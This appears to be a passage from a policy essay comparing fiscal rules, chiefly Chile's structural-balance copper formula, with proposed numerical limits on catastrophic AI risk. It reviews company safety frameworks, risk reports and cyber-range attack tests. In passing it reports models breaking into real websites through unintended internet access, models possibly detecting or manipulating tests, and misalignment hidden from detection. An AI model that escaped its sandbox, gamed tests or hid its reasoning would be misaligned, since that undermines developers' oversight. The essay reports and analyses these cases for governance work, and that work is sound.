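The remaining 1.6 points came from the cyclical adjustment. This was partly the rule working as intended, since high copper revenue was offsetting weak tax revenue and the structural balance should not count that copper revenue as permanent. But the deduction for copper had become implausibly large.

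### What the new method changed

In the last quarter of 2025, the old copper formula produced an absurd result, negative structural revenue from Codelco, because it was based on the company's sales rather than its payments to the state. Codelco sold 351,000 tonnes at US$5.45 a pound, against a reference price of US$4.09, and the formula put the windfall at 987 billion pesos. Codelco had transferred only 466 billion, so subtracting the windfall left Dipres having to record minus 520 billion pesos.

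Codelco transferred 1,754 billion pesos over the whole year, but only 74 billion, or 0.02% of GDP, counted as structural. The average since 2001 was 0.9% of GDP. The new formula, which starts from the actual transfers, would count about 1,520 billion. The difference between the two formulas is just over 0.4% of GDP and accounts for most of the change in the estimated 2025 deficit from 3.7% to 3.1%.

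| Structural balance, % of GDP | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | −3.7 | −3.7 | −2.6 | −2.5 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| Proposed method | −3.1 | −2.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.9 | −1.6 |

For 2026, Codelco accounts for 0.6 of the 0.9 points, and taxes from large private mines account for most of the rest. Re-estimating trend GDP after data revisions adds only about 0.04 points, although the estimated output gap was quite sensitive to those revisions. The budget bill had estimated 2026 output at 1.3% below trend. After the central bank raised its GDP figures, the old method, which kept the trend fixed, put output 0.64% below trend, while re-estimating the trend put it 0.85% below.

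In Technical Report 7, published in April 2026, the council criticised the old method and proposed a copper formula that accounts for costs and profit payments, because the revenue forecasts already include them. The formula also replaces Codelco's own selling price, which outsiders cannot see in time, with the public market price. This makes the calculation easier to check and probably loses little accuracy, since the two prices had a correlation of 0.94 from 2005 to 2024.

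The new method looks lenient because copper is expensive, but it would be stricter than the old one in a slump. If copper fell to US$4.00 with the reference price at US$5.37 and sales were the same as in 2025, the old formula would let the government borrow about US$3.8 billion to replace lost Codelco revenue, while the new one would allow only about US$0.8 billion. The reform makes the copper adjustment smaller in both directions.

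The problem was also known before the new government took office. When Dipres published its February study of the old formula, it said that the council had raised the problem in 2021 and warned that changing the fiscal rule was not trivial.

The timing deserves more criticism. The government announced its target of −2.6% for 2026 in June, several weeks before the decree that defines how to measure it. Under the old method, the same target would have been about −3.5%, far below the −1.1% in the budget bill. The decree also applies to a budget that was already half spent. In the decree's preamble, the Ministerio de Hacienda cites the general ban on retroactive administrative acts and an exception for acts with favourable consequences.

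Even so, the ministry handled this change better than the one it reversed in 2021, in the middle of the experts' consultation. On a later proposal, the CFA stated that it had not helped to develop the ministry's method or evaluated its results. In 2026 the CFA itself proposed the main changes to the copper adjustment, but the ministry adopted only some of its proposals. The ministry's calculation in May left out, for example, the recommendation that forecasts of output and copper prices should return to their trend values within the planning period.

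### The debt anchor

Chile has a second limit, a debt anchor of 45% of GDP, which the current government has kept. Outsiders can check it without an estimate of the output gap or a ten-year copper forecast. Later revisions to trend GDP don't change the debt ratio for past years, though a correction to GDP itself would change it slightly.

In May 2026 the budget office projected debt of 43.1% of GDP at the end of the year, 45.4% in 2028 and 46.5% in 2030. The Consejo Fiscal Autónomo was more pessimistic about the longer run. In its central projection, debt passes the 45% anchor and peaks at 48.0% in 2033 unless the government takes further measures. The council put the probability of debt exceeding the anchor in 2028 at close to one half. Debt could become unsustainable if the structural deficit and the government's other financing needs stayed at their averages of the past decade, but faster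 trend growth could bring it back below the anchor.

The council traces the problem to laws, going back about two decades, that committed the government to permanent spending based on tax forecasts that proved too optimistic. It wants the government and Congress to agree on permanent revenue or savings to match.

The outlook in the budget office's next report was slightly better. According to USS (2026), an analysis from a Chilean university, debt would now pass the anchor in 2029 and reach 45.5% in 2030 if the government spent only what existing laws require.

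Past debt is observable, but a government that wants to stay below the anchor also needs to forecast debt. The *Informe de Finanzas Públicas Primer Trimestre 2026* found that the forecasts in the previous government's last two reports were inconsistent. From one report to the next, projected deficits for 2026–2030 rose by a total of 13.5 trillion pesos, but projected debt for 2030 rose by only 3.9 trillion. A government can finance some deficits by selling assets, but the budget office concluded that the projected debt should have been higher. The unexplained 9.6 trillion pesos are about 2.6% of GDP, more than the gap between the 2026 debt projection and the anchor.

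A debt limit also reacts slowly. The structural deficit was already more than two points above target in 2025, while debt will probably stay below 45% until 2028 or 2029. By then much of the excess spending will be in laws that are hard to repeal.

The same policy can make one limit easier to meet and the other harder. USS describes a scenario in which Congress passes the government's reconstruction bill. Growth and the actual balance improve, so the government needs to borrow less, but the structural balance is worse in every year because output rises above its estimated trend. The structural balance correctly excludes the improvement if the extra growth is temporary, but if the reform permanently raises what the economy can produce, part of the improvement will be wrongly counted as a boom until the trend estimates catch up.

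The copper revision also matters for the debt anchor. If the government spends the additional US$2 billion each year and the old reference price proves more accurate, debt would rise by about 2% of GDP over four budgets. In the May projection for 2026, debt was only 1.9% of GDP below the limit.

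## Limits on catastrophic AI risk and the estimates they rest on

An AI risk limit is a ceiling on the estimated probability or expected harm of a catastrophe caused by AI. Anyone can check Chile's copper forecasts after ten years, but no such check exists for the estimate behind an AI risk limit. At the end of 2026, neither the European Union nor three leading AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) had set a numerical limit. Their rules mostly require stronger safeguards for models with particular abilities and describe the remaining risk in words such as "acceptable" or "low".

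### What an AI risk limit would restrict

An AI risk limit would restrict a company's decisions about whether to keep training a model, use it internally or release it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Whoever writes the rule has to choose both numbers and the period they apply to.

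Companies disagree on what counts as a catastrophe. The definition in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that cost $2 billion would count under the first definition but probably not under the second, so readers cannot compare a "low" risk at one company with a "low" risk at the other.

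The rule-maker also has to choose whether to limit absolute or marginal risk. If five companies offer similar models, withdrawing one removes little risk, because criminals can use the other four. Each company can then truthfully call its own marginal contribution small, even if the total risk is unacceptable.

The probability of a catastrophe is unobservable because none has happened. Suppose one expert puts it at 0.1% a year and another at 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if the first expert is right and 90% if the second is. Ten such years would therefore do little to settle the disagreement, and it would take more than 300 to favour the lower estimate by twenty to one. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but it would come too late for the limit to be useful.

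The estimate can also change the outcome. If a company adds safeguards because of a high estimate and no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether the safeguards worked or the estimate was too high.

### Capability limits as a substitute

A capability limit specifies what a model must not be able to do unless the company adds safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real-world systems. Testers can give a model such tasks and see whether it succeeds, but no test directly measures the probability of a catastrophe.

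Koessler and colleagues think risk limits are more principled than capability limits but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to set capability limits, and base decisions mainly on those limits. They think regulators should eventually define the acceptable risk. In 2024 they observed that companies had defined capability limits but did not seem to use risk limits. Without a risk limit, outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether a capability limit is too strict or too loose.

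The same capability can also pose very different risks, depending on who has access to the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A capability limit therefore only postpones the need to estimate risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and someone has to judge whether they do.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet it. This meant that OpenAI had to strengthen safeguards during development and before release, but it did not trigger a ban.

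Some AI capabilities are also hard to observe. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress is at least twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help, and automation plausibly explains much of the difference. The second test requires an estimate of the rate of progress without AI's help, which nobody can observe, much as a structural balance requires an estimate of potential output. Anthropic (2026) found that even an earlier version of the threshold had become increasingly difficult to rule out and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

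### The rules at the end of 2026

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI law. Companies that sign it commit to setting and writing down their own criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to develop, release or use a model. They normally define tiers of risk by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and companies must leave a safety margin, but including an estimate of the risk is optional. Companies send their frameworks and their reports on individual models to the European Commission's AI Office, which can question them.

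Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came closer to a binding limit. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's commitment to pause if it could not put in place the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is serious, but under the new policy a high estimate of absolute risk no longer automatically stops the company. Anthropic still promises to delay its work if it has a highly capable model, is clearly ahead of its competitors and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained.

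The policy now requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's own experts draft it, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints part of the board, must also approve. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a report. Without such a request, an outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the report's public version omits important information. Reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot block the decision.

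OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control over a model. It sorts models into three tiers by capability and does not set a maximum probability of harm. When tests could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, OpenAI has sometimes treated the threshold as crossed as a precaution. Before releasing a model, the company documents why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and outside experts contribute where OpenAI considers it appropriate.

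Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. Google uses them as one factor in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

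| | Maximum probability | Who makes the estimate | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | None; companies set their own criteria | The company | The AI Office |
| Anthropic | None | Staff; the chief executive and a designated officer approve it | The trust can request an outside review |
| OpenAI | None | Staff, with advice from an internal group | Outside experts, where OpenAI consults them |
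| Google | None | Staff | Outside experts, where Google involves them |

*The companies that signed the EU code also answer to the AI Office for their European obligations.*

The companies can change their thresholds as well as their estimates. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which it said was meant to track the threat better. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, worries in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the new wording considers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts and ignores other routes to such weapons. He also expects any leading company whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find another way around it. But he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about which models to release.

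### From test results to a probability

Analysts use scenario models to estimate the risk that a capability creates. They break the path to a catastrophe into steps, use evidence from tests and past cases where they can, and ask experts for the rest. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for example, drew on a year of interviews and on a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped run.

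An invented example illustrates the method. Suppose that ten groups a year try to cause a catastrophe, a fifth of them seek help from AI, safeguards miss a quarter of those requests, and the help adds two percentage points to a group's chance of success. AI then adds

10 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.01 catastrophes a year,

or a probability of about 1%. If the true value of each of the four inputs could be half or twice its estimate, the answer lies anywhere between 0.06% and 16%. Independent errors partly cancel out, but if each input is typically wrong by a factor of two, the result is still typically wrong by a factor of four. A limit of 2% would be easy to meet on the central estimate, yet a fairly ordinary error would mean that the true risk was twice the limit.

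Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report uses a similar structure for misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developers would reject. It divides the main risk into three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, it multiplies the probability that it exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. But it grades most of these terms in words instead of numbers.

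| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high | low | low |
| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | very low | not graded | somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | low, for probability and harm together | | low |

Nobody can multiply "very low" by "somewhat low" and compare the product with a limit. But the structure helps critics find the step they disagree with. For example, Mowshowitz accepts that widespread unknown misalignment is very unlikely, but rejects the claim that safeguards would probably contain it. He argues that if the misalignment had escaped detection, the company would be poorly placed to stop the harm.

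The errors in this model are also unlikely to cancel out. Several of the grades depend on the claim that models are bad at hiding their reasoning and actions, so Anthropic would have noticed serious misalignment. If that claim is wrong, the probability of misalignment and the share of the harm that safeguards miss both rise. The report acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail.

Some evidence against relying on detection already existed. Mowshowitz points to a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This shows that the company could miss something important for a while, but not that the models were hiding anything.

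METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report that rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one, and that the report left out the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

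METR still agreed with the rating because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the original evidence alone. An estimate can therefore be right even when the evidence offered for it is inadequate, and an outsider who sees only the rating cannot tell whether that evidence was adequate.

### How Anthropic's rating moved in 2026

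In its first Risk Report (2026), published in February, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low. That spring, in an update on its Mythos Preview model, it called the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. In August the company raised the rating to low and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, the report's arguments alone still pointed to a very low risk for the main kinds of misalignment, and Anthropic chose the higher rating because it was less certain.

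Part of the increase may reflect a real change in the risk, because the August rating covers newer models, including an unreleased one called Model 2. The increase may also be partly a revision, because the company learned something from the incidents about how models of this kind behave, which would have been relevant to the earlier rating. Outsiders cannot separate the two effects because they have only two words to compare.

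The August report also contained a clearer case of an error about the past. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report had assessed risk based on the safeguards in place, and one of them was weaker than it should have been during those eleven months. The gap may have caused no harm, but the facts behind an earlier estimate had to be corrected, as happens when a statistical office revises its GDP figures.

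Estimates may also become less precise as models improve. According to Axios, one assessment in the August report was stated with less confidence than in earlier reports because Anthropic's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A test that every new model passes cannot show which one is more capable.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk

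Unlike the company ratings, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) gives probabilities. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident. They then estimated how this chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities or if governments and companies introduced certain safeguards.

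In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. With mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and strong protections on the AI models, it fell to about 0.4%.

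Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Tests then suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025, about five years earlier than forecast. Participants had been asked about the capability and its consequences separately, so an error about the capability could change the risk estimate even if their views about epidemics stayed the same.

Suppose a limit had allowed AI to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the annual risk. Anyone who expected the capability only after 2030 would have assumed that AI would stay within the limit for years. If the experts' conditional estimate was right, AI would add 1.2 points once it had the capabilities, more than twice the limit. This comparison is rough because the 1.5% figure assumed several capabilities and no extra safeguards. Doing well on a written test is also different from growing a virus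 in a laboratory.

A later trial addressed that last difference by testing whether access to AI models helped people with laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the results and then showed them the outcome. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, which shows that new evidence about AI can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it.

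If a future trial instead found that AI made people five times as successful in the laboratory, the forecasters would expect an outbreak to become about twice as likely. Laboratory work is only one of the obstacles to causing an epidemic, so a large gain in capability may produce a smaller rise in risk.

The forecasters' risk estimates also moved closer together once they had seen the trial results and one another's forecasts. They may have learned from good evidence, but agreement alone does little to show that estimates are accurate, as the Irish estimates for 2006 showed. The forecasters' estimates are harder to test than the Irish ones because a year without an epidemic is the most likely outcome whether the risk is 0.3% or 1.5%.

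### Cyber capabilities that change within months

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures capability more directly, by having models attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and requires 32 steps to get from first access to full control. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

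| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | | 6 |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second model to solve the range. The last row comes from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also solved a second range, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had solved that range, so the improvement is more likely to be real.

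AISI also estimates how fast such capabilities grow. It measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

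At the slower rate, the length of task a model can handle grows from one hour to nearly three in a year. At the faster rate, it grows to almost six hours, and after two years the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than four. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon exceeded even the faster forecast. Anyone who had based safeguards on the November trend would have had much less time than planned.

The pace of improvement continued with GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult class.

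Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. AISI notes that the ranges, unlike a well-defended network, have no active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so a success rate on a range may overstate what the model could do against a real company. But results from ten attempts may understate what a determined attacker could achieve with thousands.

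A risk estimate for cyberattacks also has to include how many attackers can get such a model and how quickly defenders, who can now use the same models, repair their systems. Two analysts could therefore accept every result from AISI and Irregular and still disagree about whether the probability of a catastrophic attack has risen tenfold or hardly at all.

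## What the fiscal cases suggest for AI risk limits

A regulator that set a numerical AI risk limit would have to decide whose estimate counts and what happens when the estimate changes. Writers on AI thresholds usually look to industries that manage physical hazards. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. The OECD's blog post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports on a discussion that included people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Fiscal rules are not among these comparisons, so the lessons this section draws from fiscal rules are inferences, and they are weakest where an AI catastrophe would differ from a budget deficit.

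### How the fiscal rules differ

| | Who makes the estimate | When it may change | Does anyone reopen past verdicts? | Observable limit beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU before 2024 | The Commission, with a method the member states agree | At every forecast, but the Commission sets each year's requirement the spring before | Only until the spring after the year | Deficit of 3% of GDP, debt of 60% |
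| Britain, 1997–2008 | The Treasury | Whenever the Treasury redates the cycle | Yes | Debt of 40% of GDP |
| Switzerland | Officials, with a published formula | At every forecast, and once after the year | Once, and the difference goes into an account | None in the debt brake itself |
| Germany | The finance ministry, with an EU-based method | The ministry fixes potential output for the budget year and updates actual GDP | Only for actual GDP | The EU's deficit and debt limits |
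| Chile | Panels forecast, the ministry calculates | Once a year, after revisions to the national accounts, or after an extraordinary consultation | No, but a revised series appears beside the original | Debt of 45% of GDP |

The EU's rules on timing were more lopsided than the table suggests. The European Commission (2019) explains in its handbook on the Stability and Growth Pact that it reopened a requirement only where this helped the government. It did so if the output gap turned out to be below −3% or the country closer to its objective than first estimated. To allow for uncertainty, it treated a structural balance within a quarter of a point of the objective as meeting it. The plausibility check introduced in 2016 looked only for output gap estimates that seemed too high, which would lead the rules to require too much saving.

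All three provisions gave governments the benefit of the doubt. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid needless austerity in a slump. When the risk is a catastrophe, underestimating it is the more dangerous mistake, so an AI regulator would want provisions that do the opposite.

### The same revision under five designs

Suppose a law caps the annual probability that a given AI model causes a catastrophe at 0.10%. A developer estimates the risk of its new model at 0.06% and releases it. A year later, new evidence leads experts to estimate that the risk over that year was 0.15%. No catastrophe has occurred. None of the five designs would have stopped the release, because the estimate at the time was below the limit. They differ in what goes on record for the past year and in what the developer would have to do next.

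| Design modelled on | Verdict on the past year | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Compliant | The developer reduces the risk from 0.15% in steps |
| Britain | Depends on which years the developer counts | Nothing, if the average is low enough |
| Switzerland | 0.05 points over the limit | The developer makes up for the excess later |
| Germany | Depends on the cause of the revision | The full 0.15% counts from the next year |
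| Chile | Compliant at 0.06%, with 0.15% published alongside | Nothing until the next annual round, unless someone calls an extraordinary one |

Under the European design, a public body would estimate the risk of every developer's models with a common method. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them, which could start a race to the bottom. A common method would address that problem. The design's gradual adjustment is harder to defend. If the developer had to cut the risk by 0.01 points a year, the model would take five years to return to the limit. Governments adjust slowly because sudden cuts hurt the economy, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict access within a day.

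The British design leaves the estimate with the developer. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a survey of experts, warns that AI companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. If the limit applies to an average and the developer chooses the period, it can also add two earlier years with estimates of 0.05% and 0.06%, which lowers the average to 0.087%. A law could sensibly cap the total risk over several years, but only if it fixed the years in advance. The parallel with budgets is also imperfect, because a surplus reduces a government's debt and so makes a later deficit easier to bear, whereas a safe year does not reduce the harm from a later catastrophe.

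A Swiss-style formula would calculate the risk from published test results, so anyone could repeat the calculation. But it would reach 0.15% only if the new evidence concerned something in the formula. If criminals had found a way around safeguards that the formula treated as constant, it would still give 0.06%. If the formula captured the excess, the developer would have to offset those 0.05 points, which it could do by keeping the risk at 0.05% for a year. The Swiss Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026) describes the fiscal equivalent, in which officials debit a structural deficit to the compensation account. Repaying a deficit can restore public finances to where they would have been. Extra caution in the second year would bring the total risk over two years back to 0.20%, but it would not help if the catastrophe had happened in the first.

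Under the German design, whether a developer complies depends on why the risk estimate rose. Suppose 50% more people used the model than expected, which raises the estimate from 0.06% to 0.09%. Experts also conclude that the model helps each attacker more than they had thought, which raises it to 0.15%. A German-style rule would update the number of users, as it updates actual GDP, but keep the earlier estimate of how much the model helps each attacker. The recorded risk would be 0.09%, and the developer would be compliant.

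Chile's design gives the most transparent record, because it preserves what people believed at the time and shows what they learned later. But nobody has to act on the new figure before the next annual round, and the ministry decides whether to call an extraordinary consultation. If AI developers had the same choice, the company with the most to lose from a higher risk estimate would decide whether to request a new one.

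### Should an estimate be frozen?

There is a good case for freezing in budgeting. The European Commission fixed its requirements in advance because a significant deviation could lead to financial sanctions, and governments needed to know what they had to achieve. Kremer, Kuckuck and Wendorff (2022), in *Konjunkturbereinigung in der Schuldenbremse reformieren*, worry instead that an abrupt revision forces an abrupt change in taxes or spending. They do not regard revisions as a flaw of particular methods, since economists have to reassess the outlook after a surprise.

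They therefore propose that the German debt brake phase in revisions, so that the government has to absorb more of a downward revision the earlier it learns of it. If officials lower their estimate of cyclically adjusted tax revenue shortly before parliament passes a budget, the government may borrow the whole difference for that year. If the revision comes in the May before the budget year, it may borrow 75% of the difference. This falls to 50% if the revision comes a year earlier than that, and 25% if it comes two years earlier. For the 2021 budget, this would have raised permitted cyclical borrowing from €12.8 billion to €22.7 billion.

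This approach would not suit an AI release. If testers found a serious flaw a week before release, a phased rule would exclude that finding, even though it would be the most relevant evidence available.

There is a better argument for freezing in the case of AI. If a higher estimate automatically led to a fine for the past year, developers would have a reason not to look for evidence that might raise it. Making the verdict on the past year final removes that reason, provided the developer disclosed what it knew at the time. The developer could still be required to stop running the model this year.

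If the catastrophe would kill one million people, an annual risk of 0.15% means 1,500 expected deaths a year, compared with 1,000 at the limit. Keeping the model in use for another year because the estimate is frozen therefore adds 500 expected deaths beyond what the law allows. When Spain overestimated its structural balance by two points of GDP, it took on extra debt, which a government can repay. A developer cannot compensate for a catastrophe afterwards, and a larger catastrophe leaves fewer people to correct the rule.

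An AI rule could therefore apply the European asymmetry in reverse. A higher estimate would count immediately, while a lower one would count only after an outside review. False alarms would sometimes stop useful models. If experts lowered the 0.15% to 0.07% three months later, hospitals, companies and people who use the model to find and repair software flaws would have lost access unnecessarily. Restricting the riskiest uses first would reduce that harm but not eliminate it.

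Some releases can't be undone if the estimate changes, whatever the law says. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. Revising the estimate to 0.15% after that can't change the decision. The estimate at release therefore needs a much larger margin for error than it would for a model the developer can switch off.

### What a panel could correct

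Chile's expert panels are the obvious model for taking the risk estimate away from developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions proposals for panels of interested groups, but those panels would help decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas Chile's experts only supply forecasts.

Suppose ten experts estimate the risk of the new model. One says 0.01%, eight give figures that average 0.06%, and one says 1%. The regulator would block the release if it used the plain average, 0.149%, but allow it if it used the trimmed mean, 0.06%. Trimming hardly changed Chile's copper price in 2026, but estimates of small probabilities can differ by a factor of a hundred, so the choice of average may determine whether a model is released.

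Trimming would prevent one alarmed expert from blocking every model. Without it, a single estimate of 1% among ten is enough to bring the mean to the 0.10% limit, even if the other nine are zero. But trimming would also exclude that expert's estimate if the expert were the only one who had noticed a real flaw. An AI panel could still use the trimmed mean but publish the reasons behind each estimate, as Chile does. A regulator could then require a written answer to the most pessimistic expert's reasons before it allowed a release.

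Averaging cannot remove an error that all the experts share. Suppose every expert assumed that the model's safeguards would miss 20% of dangerous requests, but the safeguards actually miss 50%. The true risk is then two and a half times what each expert thought, and the trimmed mean should have been 0.15%. A panel of 250 experts would have made the same mistake. Such errors are likely with AI because outside experts depend on the developer for much of what they know about its safeguards. Chile's experts also work with data and parameters that the ministry supplies, but they can check copper prices for themselves.

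It would also be hard to tell which experts are good. Chile's minister can judge panel members by their record, but a record would not distinguish an expert who puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 0.06% from one who puts it at 0.15%, because a year without a catastrophe is by far the most likely outcome under either estimate. A regulator could instead score experts on related questions that are answered sooner, such as how well a model will do on next month's tests, but an expert who forecasts test results well may still estimate the risk of rare disasters badly.

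Even a perfect panel would not bind a developer that controlled the formula. Chile's new method lowered the estimated structural deficit for 2026 without any change in the experts' forecasts. An AI developer could get a larger reduction by switching from absolute to marginal risk. If it argued that competitors' models would cause a risk of 0.10% anyway, the panel's estimate of 0.15% would become 0.05%. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers already measure marginal risk from different baselines. Either definition may be reasonable, but a developer should not be able to choose between them after seeing the estimate.

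Deutsche Bundesbank's *Requirements regarding the cyclical adjustment procedure under the new debt rule* (2011) proposes a safeguard against this problem. Germany's central bank was worried about a new EU method that would have allowed larger cyclical deficits in 2010 and later years. The same method implied that the rule, had it existed then, would have allowed Germany to borrow too much between 1985 and 2001. A government that changed method in 2010 would have gained the extra room to borrow without offsetting the earlier excess. The bank therefore wanted any new method applied back to the start of the rule, with the difference entered in the control account. It also wanted method changes to be rare.

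AI developers cannot easily keep their methods of estimating risk unchanged, because old tests become inadequate for new models. It is more practical for a developer that introduces a new method to publish the results of both the old and new methods for its new model and its earlier ones. If the new method halved every estimate, outsiders would see that the drop came from the method and not from better safeguards.

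### Leaving room for revisions

The simplest protection against revisions is to stay well below the limit. The Deutsche Bundesbank advised German governments not to use up their permitted borrowing in normal years, so that bad news would not force sudden cuts. If AI risk estimates had typically been revised by a factor of 2.5 in the past, an operating ceiling of 0.04% would leave room for one such revision, because 0.04% times 2.5 is 0.10%. Under that ceiling, the developer in the example would have had to cut its model's estimated risk of 0.06% by a third before release, for instance with better safeguards.

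The margin's drawback is that it also restricts models that meet the legal limit. Developers would have to delay or restrict every model with an estimate between 0.04% and 0.10%, or pay for more protection. If downward revisions are as common as upward ones, about half of these models are safer than their estimates suggest. Delay would also postpone any benefits from them, in medicine or in defending computer networks. Kremer and colleagues note the same drawback in budgeting, where a safety margin makes policy stricter on average than the rule requires. Legislators might reasonably ask why they should set the legal limit at 0.10% if they want developers to aim for 0.04%. One answer is that the margin can shrink as estimates improve, while the limit on the actual risk stays the same.

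A margin of this size would still fail fairly often. If half of all revisions are larger than a factor of 2.5, and half of those are upward, then a quarter of the models estimated at exactly 0.04% would later exceed the limit. Reducing that share to one in twenty would take a ceiling of about 0.01%, assuming that the logarithms of the revisions follow a bell curve, and would rule out many more models. Choosing the margin therefore means deciding how often society is willing to be wrong, and the record of past revisions can only inform that decision.

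A margin helps with honest errors, but it does not make the estimate independent. If the margin lowers the threshold from 0.10% to 0.04%, a developer with an estimate of 0.05% has the same incentive to shade it below 0.04% as it would otherwise have had to shade 0.11% below 0.10%.

### What hindsight reveals about a catastrophe that did not happen

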